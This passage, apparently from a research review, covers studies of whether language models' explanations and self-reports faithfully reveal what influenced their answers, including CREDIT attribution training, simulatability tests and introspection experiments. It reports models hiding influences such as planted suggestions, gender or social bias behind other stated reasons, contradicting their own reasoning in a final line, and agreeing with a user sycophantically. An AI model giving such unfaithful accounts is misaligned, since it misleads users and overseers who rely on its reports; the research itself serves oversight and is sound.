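Next, the model answers the same questions four times without the extra information. The software then uses the rule above to label each piece of information as influential or not, so no human annotation is needed. The labels are specific to the model, because a suggestion that changes one model's answer may match the answer another model would give anyway.

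The software then rewrites the final line and leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged. If the suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". If it was non-influential, the new line is "RELIED ON: none". Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the edited responses, with at most two non-influential examples for each influential one.

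The researchers changed only the line but trained the model on the whole response. When they trained it on the line alone, it learned to write the line but usually stopped giving an answer. Training on the answer and the line, without the reasoning, worked at least as well as training on the whole response.

On a test set of 105 trivia questions, four open models improved as follows.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After CREDIT | Omissions after | False attributions after |
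|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

On the 1,708 questions that the commercial models answered, the four small models trained for the task scored 0.79 to 0.81, well above GPT-5.5's 0.66. The large commercial models only received an instruction, so the comparison shows that the skill can be taught cheaply, not that small models are naturally better at it.

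However, a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it does almost as well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89. On the large question set, this rule beat the trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.87 to 0.80. It works because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. But users can already see whether an answer agrees with their suggestion, and they need to know whether the model would have given the same answer anyway. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, the rule scores exactly 0.5, while the three trained models built on Qwen scored 0.69 to 0.82, so the line gives users new information.

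The method does not show that the models inspect their own computation, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it does. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence fairly well. Given two cases in which the model had agreed with the suggestion, one where the suggestion was influential and one where it was not, the classifier ranked the influential case higher 78% of the time. This rose to 87% when the classifier also saw the model's own line. A model could achieve much of this accuracy by learning which questions it tends to find hard.

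### Acknowledgement that stays in the reasoning

The alternatives to CREDIT failed the same test. Qwen3-8B scored 0.51 when told to name information only if the answer would change without it. It scored 0.50 after training on lines shuffled between examples, so learning the format is not enough.

The most informative failure was verbalization fine-tuning, a method Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. Zhou and colleagues used the same examples as for CREDIT but put the acknowledgement in the reasoning, as a sentence stating that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. After training, the reasoning acknowledged influence with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line omitted every influential suggestion.

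One possible explanation is that the training examples still ended with the model's original line, which was usually "none" for influential suggestions. To test this, the researchers repeated the training without that line, and the result hardly changed. The final line credited none of the 52 influential suggestions.

In CREDIT, the reasoning often contains a draft of the attribution. After training, the final line contradicted that draft in 26% of the responses that had one, up from 2%. In one case, the model was asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated. It answered Fidel Castro instead of Leon Trotsky because a tag next to the question gave Castro as the verified answer. The model credited the tag in its reasoning, but its final line was "RELIED ON: none". An overseer who can read both the reasoning and the final line should not assume that the final line is more reliable.

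Some researchers deliberately train a model's reasoning or explanations, because monitoring software can read the reasoning trace even if users never do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if a second model can use it to predict how the first would answer a changed question. With planted cues, the changed question is the same one without the cue. The trace should therefore name the cue as an influence if it changed the answer, and not otherwise. If a trace fails, the model rewrites it, and the researchers train on the successful rewrites while penalizing the originals.

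In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's answer agreed with her and called the matter minor. After training, its trace contained an explanation of why the act was inconsiderate, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer still agreed with her. Hase and Potts accept this because they are trying to make the influence visible rather than remove it.

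On a set of logic questions, the share of influential cues that the second model detected from the trace rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. Detailed instructions helped much less than training, but a prompt that described the test to the model worked fairly well in place of training.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the explanations that a model writes after making a decision. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to help, but if the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", it might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the decision or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

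They compared this with training a model to answer yes or no when asked if an inserted word had changed its decision. The yes-or-no training worked, raising the correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's predictions and the actual effects from about 0 to 0.54. But the model's explanations still failed to mention the words. With the reward for explanations, the correlation between mention and influence reached 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If half of the words are influential and the explanations mention half of them, a correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (For hints about what the user believes, the paper reports identical scores for the two kinds of training, so the results for inserted words are a safer basis for comparison.)

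A weakness of this experiment is that the researchers measured influence only once, on the original model. Training may change the model's decisions, so the reward may be based on decisions it no longer makes. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by measuring influence again for each trained model. They also tried a version of Cheah and colleagues' reward, which left the final line near chance. However, they omitted parts of the original set-up and draw no conclusion about the method.

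### Sources that the training did not cover

CREDIT's training carries over only partly to sources that were not in the training data. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when an answer appeared in a tag next to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when users claimed to be professors. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when the researchers reworded the sources. On an existing benchmark's longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

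The training produced almost no improvement for notes in the system prompt. When a note there simply stated the answer, the trained model nearly always followed it, even when it was wrong, but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. This is worrying for agents because developers often put important information in the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues did not test retrieved memories, such as the refund agent's note. If the shop's software inserted memories into the system prompt, the training might not help at all.

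Training a model to report one kind of influence can even make it worse at reporting others. A version of Qwen3-8B that had seen only user suggestions during training got better at reporting those, but its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. When a tool output had influenced its answer, it usually wrote "none". It had apparently learned only to choose between "your suggested answer" and "none", not to look for other sources.

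Hase and Potts also found that their training helped more with cues that favor an answer than with cues that count against one. It raised a combined score for detection and false alarms from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading cues, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Zhou and colleagues do not examine dissuading effects, because they count information as influential only if the model gives the answer it supports. But these effects matter for agents. A note that replacements earn low ratings could be why the shop's agent did not ship one.

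After CREDIT, Qwen3-8B still made errors on 339 of 2,121 scored responses (16%) across six types of source, three of which were not in the training data. Tags next to the question and notes in the system prompt accounted for 92 of its 197 omissions, but it also omitted 17% of influential user suggestions, which it had been trained to report. Annotators examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model would have given the same answer anyway, as in the Monopoly example, which is a real case. The *Dallas* example is also real and is typical of the omissions. In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model adopted an answer it would not have given on its own and presented it as its own knowledge. The annotators also questioned 8 of the 100 labels, for instance because the software had treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers.

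Rerunning the model is more accurate than asking it what changed its answer. One extra answer without the suggestion reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the extra answer is one of the four that determined the label. Zhou and colleagues argue that reruns are not always practical, because each piece of information requires at least one more response, and removing a tool's output from the middle of an agent's run is hard to do without changing the task. A trained report would be most useful in those cases, but all the experiments use questions with short answers, so how well it would work there is unknown.

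### When either cue would have been enough

Zhou and colleagues stress that their test measures whether an answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the model relied on it internally. If the information reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, the test classifies it as non-influential, however much the model used it.

The test therefore misses the same cues as leave-one-out attribution. In Case A, where either the note or the customer's angry tone is enough for a refund, at least three of the four reruns without the note will still end in a refund about 95% of the time. The same is true of reruns without the tone, so an agent trained on these labels would learn to write "RELIED ON: none". In Case B, where a refund requires both cues, it would learn to name both.

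A manager would probably misread the line in Case A. The instruction defines "none" as answering from one's own knowledge alone, so the manager might conclude that the agent had weighed the case on its merits. Zhou and colleagues point out that finding information that matters only in combination would require rerunning the prompt with combinations of pieces removed. Their prompts with several pieces always included conflicting answers, so they did not test two sources that support the same answer.

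An agent's report could distinguish Case A from Case B by stating what the agent would have done with each cue alone. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested such reports from ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received two inputs, gave an answer, and then stated which answer it would have given with each input alone. If both stated answers match the actual answer, the report implies that either input was enough, as in Case A; if neither matches, it implies that the model needed both, as in Case B. The researchers then ran the model on each input separately and classified its real answers in the same way.

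The models often misreported which inputs their answers depended on. One task was to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. The models reported needing both inputs for 14.3% of films, but the reruns put the figure at 38%. Another task was to calculate the maximum flow through a network, given as both text and a picture with the same information. The models reported that either version alone would have been enough in 88.3% of cases, but this was true in 54.6%. These are overall rates, so they can hide further errors on individual questions that cancel out.

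Javadov and colleagues also showed the models one of two inputs and asked what they would answer with both. In the typical film test, adding the missing input changed the answer 70.1% of the time, but the typical rate at which models predicted a change was no higher than 9.6% on any of the four tasks. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers set up the test. A film's genres had to match exactly, so one extra genre counted as a change. The prompt also told the models that it was normal to repeat their answer if the other input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two of the models, the typical predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. In most of the comparisons with alternative wordings, the models still underestimated how often their answers would change.

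### Influences that nobody planted

Researchers can delete a planted suggestion because it is a separate sentence. Other influences, such as a job applicant's gender, appear throughout the text, and a model may be less likely to mention them. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whether models' explanations mention such influences.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never gender.

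To find such patterns without knowing in advance what to look for, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept is different or missing. The effect of a concept C is the average distance between the model's answers to the changed questions and its answers to the original:

CE(C) = average over changes c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ),

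where x is the question, Y the answer, and D_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the nursing example, the swap changed the probabilities for the two candidates from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The researchers compare this with the share of explanations that present the concept as influential, which was zero for gender. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts. Since each question has only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information from similar questions.

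Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. On the first set, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide margins of error. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it was impossible to tell, and explained that the information was ambiguous, without mentioning wealth. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it frequently picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The question was still ambiguous, so ambiguity cannot have been the only reason GPT-4o had declined to choose. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the model to be careful when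 a question mentions social groups.

GPT-3.5 had the highest score on these questions, but its explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed this kind of caution. An employer who relied on the scores alone to choose a model for comparing applicants would pick the wrong one.

In one of the medical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Its explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answers, and almost always cited her refusal of further treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), so a doctor checking the cited findings would have had no reason to look at it.

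## Do explanations help an observer predict what the system will do?

A manager who reads an agent's explanation of one refund will probably use it to guess what the agent will do with the next customer. Researchers can test such guesses. An observer sees a system's decision in one case and predicts its decision in a related case, first without the system's explanation and then with it. Simulatability is how well the observer can predict the system's behaviour, and the simulatability gain is how much the explanation improves those predictions.

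Suppose the manager knows only that the agent refunded an angry customer whose parcel was late. A second angry customer also has a late parcel, but this time the agent's memory contains no note about ratings. The manager would probably predict another refund. If the agent had explained that the note led to the first refund, the manager would predict a delivery update instead. The engineer then runs the agent on the second case to see which prediction was right, and repeats the test with many pairs of cases.

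Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them. The gain is A₁ − A₀. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the explanations close 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The same gain from 0.50 would close only 12% of the gap. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

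Mayne and colleagues treat this number as a measure of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, which an observer can then apply to a similar case. Researchers can use the measure without knowing the true cause of the decision, choosing an attribution method, or translating prose into token scores. It also doesn't rely on hints that change the model's answer. In a blog post about the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that the newest models increasingly ignore such hints, and that Anthropic stopped using the hint test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

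### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues used cases from seven public datasets. Three cover medical conditions (heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer). The other four cover employees who may leave a company, incomes in the 1994 US census, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Software turned each record into a short description, such as one of a married woman under 30 with an entry-level job and a low salary. A model then had to predict whether she was likely to leave the company soon and explain its answer. The 18 models ranged from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to leading commercial models of late 2025.

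For each description, the researchers looked for neighbours, which were other records in the same dataset that differed from it in at most two features. They required a mix of true outcomes among the neighbours so that no single answer would be right for all of them. For the moral dilemmas, which they generated with software, they paired scenarios that involved the same kinds of people. Each dataset yielded 1,000 pairs. Five smaller or cheaper AI models served as observers.

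Using real records avoids the implausible people that automatic editing can create. The researchers applied the method of Matton and colleagues, which changes one concept at a time, to the same data. It produced an executive on a very low salary and a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. The neighbours also have to be close to the original. In an example from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the observer must predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. That depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation does not cover.

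Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The table includes the lowest and highest normalised gains.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
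| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but this pattern did not extend to the commercial models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, did about as well as GPT-5.2.

The subject of the questions made a bigger difference. Explanations closed 42.8% of the gap on the diabetes cases but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, widening the gap by 30.4%. Some errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have closed 77.8% of the gap, while its explanations closed only 35.6%.

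### A principle that fails when the genders change

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the neighbouring case wrongly after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The rate includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so the explanations did not cause all of these errors.

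In one moral dilemma, two models' explanations would have misled an observer. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it will hit a barrier and kill its passengers, two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing the road on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and also switched. Neither explanation gave gender as a reason, and anyone who had believed either one would have predicted that the car would continue ahead after the swap.

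In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education did not. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the women differed in both, this pair cannot show which one mattered, which is a disadvantage of using real neighbours instead of changing one feature at a time.

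Such examples were not typical of the income data. Misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age differed between the two cases, but they were more common when education or occupation differed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the unfaithfulness came mostly from the difficulty of explaining how relevant factors affect a decision, not from hiding social bias.

### Attributions and self-reports on the same scale

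An observer cannot read attribution scores as an explanation until someone puts them into words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put the scores into words, which let them compare attributions and self-reports in the same prediction test. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. The observer, GPT-5 mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and had to predict the model's answer to the second.

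The attribution method, a relative of SHAP, scored the sentences and words of the passage by how much they influenced the first answer. Software then inserted the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template stating that the model mainly relied on it. The models also produced two kinds of self-report, a justification written after the answer and step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

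| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Key word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Key sentence and key word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The same evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The attribution method found useful sentences. For Llama, the key sentence added 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a randomly chosen sentence. But single words barely helped, and most of the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation.

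One question, which asked a model to name the person who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, suggests why. The model correctly answered Arthur Woolf. The key word was "Arthur", which adds nothing to the answer. The key sentence also included the fact that Woolf's engine built on a method invented in 1804 to reduce heating and cooling. The fluent version kept the patent but dropped the earlier invention.

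Such details were valuable because GPT-5 mini's prompts did not include the passage. A quotation from the passage could help GPT-5 mini answer the second question even if it showed nothing about how the model had answered the first. The benefit also depended on the observer. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the key sentence added only 3.9.

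They also trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data. Adding attributions changed its accuracy in predicting the imitated model's answers by only −1.0 to 0.2 points. Adding reasoning raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral.

Reasoning may not keep its advantage over other self-reports when the traces are long. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped observers more than the models' reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long on average. The reasoning in Hong and Roth's experiment averaged only 31 to 36 words, depending on the model.

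### Is the information about the model or about the task?

Hong and Roth conclude that a model's reasoning helps an observer predict its answers mostly by providing information about the task, and less by providing information about the model itself. They gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points with Llama's own reasoning, 22.8 with Qwen's and 19.0 with Mistral's. Across all combinations, another model's reasoning provided 79% to 98% of the gain from the model's own. It should have helped much less if the benefit came mainly from learning how a particular model decides.

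In one example, GPT-5 mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about a passage. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the model's reasoning, GPT-5 mini guessed 1890. With the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied that fact.

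Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more helpful in all five families, even when the other model was stronger, but the difference was small. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. For the Gemma models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Other models' explanations therefore provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family, which is close to what Hong and Roth found.

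The remaining difference can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had only recently joined, while Claude's stressed that her salary was low for her age and education. In the neighbouring case, an employee who had been at the company longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

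Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that models have information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. But the other models were explaining their own decisions, which happened to be the same as the first model's, rather than trying to explain the first model's decision. A model that had studied many of GPT-5.2's earlier predictions might have explained GPT-5.2 better. Mayne and colleagues also mention in their blog post that models may simply have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

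### What AI observers do with an explanation

An AI observer may predict a system's output well because it can solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers, including one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, which meant an observer that always gave the correct answer would match the classifier only 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the possible answers scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

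Explanations then made little difference. For one group of professions, a method that described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" scored 0.712 on average, the same as a method that offered "scholarship" and "professor" for that class.

One remedy is to replace the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_0", so the observer has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues found that an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. The highest-scoring explanation was a deliberately empty one that only revealed which profession each label stood for.

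Subtracting the accuracy without explanations, as in the formula above, corrects for what the observer can predict alone. It does not correct for hints about the task inside the explanation, or for a bias that Mayne and colleagues found in their observers. Without explanations, the observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the decision sound firm, whether or not it gave the real reason.

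The size of the gain also depends on how capable the observer is. Given the same set of explanations, Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% as an observer, closing about 34% of the gap to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, closing about 23% of it.

Results with AI observers may not carry over to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses AI observers instead of people because earlier work found that simulatability correlates with human ratings of usefulness. But in an earlier experiment, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose much more.

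### The choice of neighbouring cases

Explanations were less helpful when Mayne and colleagues allowed neighbouring cases to differ in up to five features. This is expected, since an explanation of one decision covers only some of the factors that could affect a very different case.

How much explanations help also depends on how the question is changed. In their earlier experiment, Hong and Roth altered yes-or-no questions in several ways, such as replacing a key term (asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car) or changing a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds"). Explanations usually helped the weaker of two AI observers most when a key term had changed, while changes of quantity were among the cases where they helped the stronger observer most. Adding background facts to the question left little room for improvement, because the stronger observer already predicted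 62.7% of those answers correctly without an explanation. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for harder cases and got a much less favourable result. They searched user conversations, most of them real, for surprising behaviour, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, when asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

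Karvonen and colleagues tested the explanations of two Qwen models with five observers. Each observer received a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The explanations did not improve predictions over the conversation alone. Training the models on the agent's findings made their explanations more useful to weak observers but made strong observers' predictions worse, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

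A related example shows how a sensible reason can lead to a wrong prediction. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always picked it, and its reasoning trace cited the show's popularity. An observer who believed this would expect the model to pick the show wherever it appeared in the list. But when the researchers moved it to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

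Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient's description lists the possible reasons, so an explanation only has to convey how the model weighs them. In an open-ended conversation, the cause may be something that neither the user nor the model would be likely to mention, such as the order of a list. An agent's trajectory is more like the conversation, so a good score on patient records is weak evidence that the agent's explanation of an unexpected refund would be correct.

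### Good predictions from a wrong account

Even perfect predictions would not show that an explanation describes the process behind a decision. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of a slide rule, two sticks with logarithmic scales that can reproduce people's ability to multiply, though most people don't multiply that way. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that two scientific models can match a phenomenon on every input while only one shares its internal structure, so matching behaviour cannot show which one does.

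The refund agent's account would be wrong in the same way if the agent said it wanted a high rating when it had only copied a past action. The manager would still correctly predict a refund whenever the note was present, and the shop's past records would contain no neighbouring case in which the two processes led to different decisions.

A faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction. In a dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked the first option arbitrarily, because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was as faithful as it could be, but it would not help an observer predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot handle such cases. They propose asking the model the same question repeatedly and comparing how often it gives each answer with how often the observer expects it to.

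## Does an accurate self-report come from the process it describes?

Even if reruns confirm everything the refund agent tells the manager about the note, the tone and the delay, its report may not be grounded in the process that produced the decision. The agent could have guessed from common sense, inferred the cause from the transcript, or recalled a fact about itself learned in training. A guess fails when the real cause is surprising, an inference fails when the transcript contains few clues, and a recalled fact may be out of date.

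### What people know about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments and argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Some participants had not noticed what influenced them, and others had noticed it but did not realize that it had affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, as an onlooker might. If so, an accurate explanation does not prove self-knowledge. For example, a diner who orders soup on a cold day and cites the weather may well be right, but a stranger would give the same reason.

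People can even justify choices they never made. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) describes experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters trick participants into believing they picked the other face, and the participants then explain why it is more attractive.

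But people sometimes describe their own choices much more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between options that differed in several attributes, such as rental homes, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred the actual process from the choices. The accuracy of the reports varied a lot, but it was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

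The two results are compatible. Someone comparing homes can see the rent and the floor area and knows that both are relevant, but can't report an influence they never noticed.

The measured accuracy of a self-report also depends on how researchers describe the choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI answers with how they rated 29,347 of them. People who gave an attribute high priority did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that other people perceived as strong on it. With only the first measure, the researchers might have concluded that these people did not know what they wanted.

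### Preferences that a model cannot guess

To rule out common sense as the source of an accurate self-report, researchers can give a model preferences that nobody would expect. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They used 100 kinds of decision, each with its own character, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Thor choosing a refrigerator. In each decision, the options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

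Let ω_i be the weight of attribute i, and o_i an option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. The character chooses the option with the larger total

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The training data never included the random weights behind those choices. The models then made new choices, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best accounted for them. These learned weights correlated with the original weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had picked up most of the preferences.

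The researchers then showed the model two condos in a fresh context, with none of its earlier choices visible, and asked it to state how heavily it was weighing each attribute without announcing a decision. They averaged ten of these self-reports for each character and compared the averages with the learned weights.

| Correlation between reported weights and those the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
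|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models in the first row had not learned the preferences and could not guess them, so common sense was almost no help. The models also could not infer the weights from their past choices, because each report was made in a separate context.

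These correlations do not show that the models' reports reflected how large each weight was. If a model gave every attribute the same size but always correctly reported whether it counted for or against an option, its reports would correlate with evenly spread random weights at about 0.87. Getting the direction right about 81% of the time would be enough for 0.54. A manager could use such reports to judge whether the note made a refund more likely, but not whether it outweighed the customer's tone.

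For the third row, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the original random weights as the correct answers, rather than the learned weights, because the learned weights probably leaned a little towards common sense and the models could have improved merely by reporting that lean. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy.

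The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models had to rely on their own idea of what each character would like. This result is the most relevant to real agents, whose habits are not randomly generated, but it is also the least well controlled. A model that assumes most people prefer tasty cereal can use that assumption both to choose and to report, so its reports will match its choices even if it has no access to how it chose. The further training may also have taught the models how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

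Recall could still explain the accurate reports, because Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. They acknowledge that training the models to choose for Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's taste. Suppose that training left two separate traces in the network, one that controls the choices and one that holds the description. The reports would be accurate, but altering the first trace later would not change them. If the choices and reports both depend on a single trace, altering it would change both, and the reports would be grounded. The correlations in the table could be identical in the two cases.

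### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

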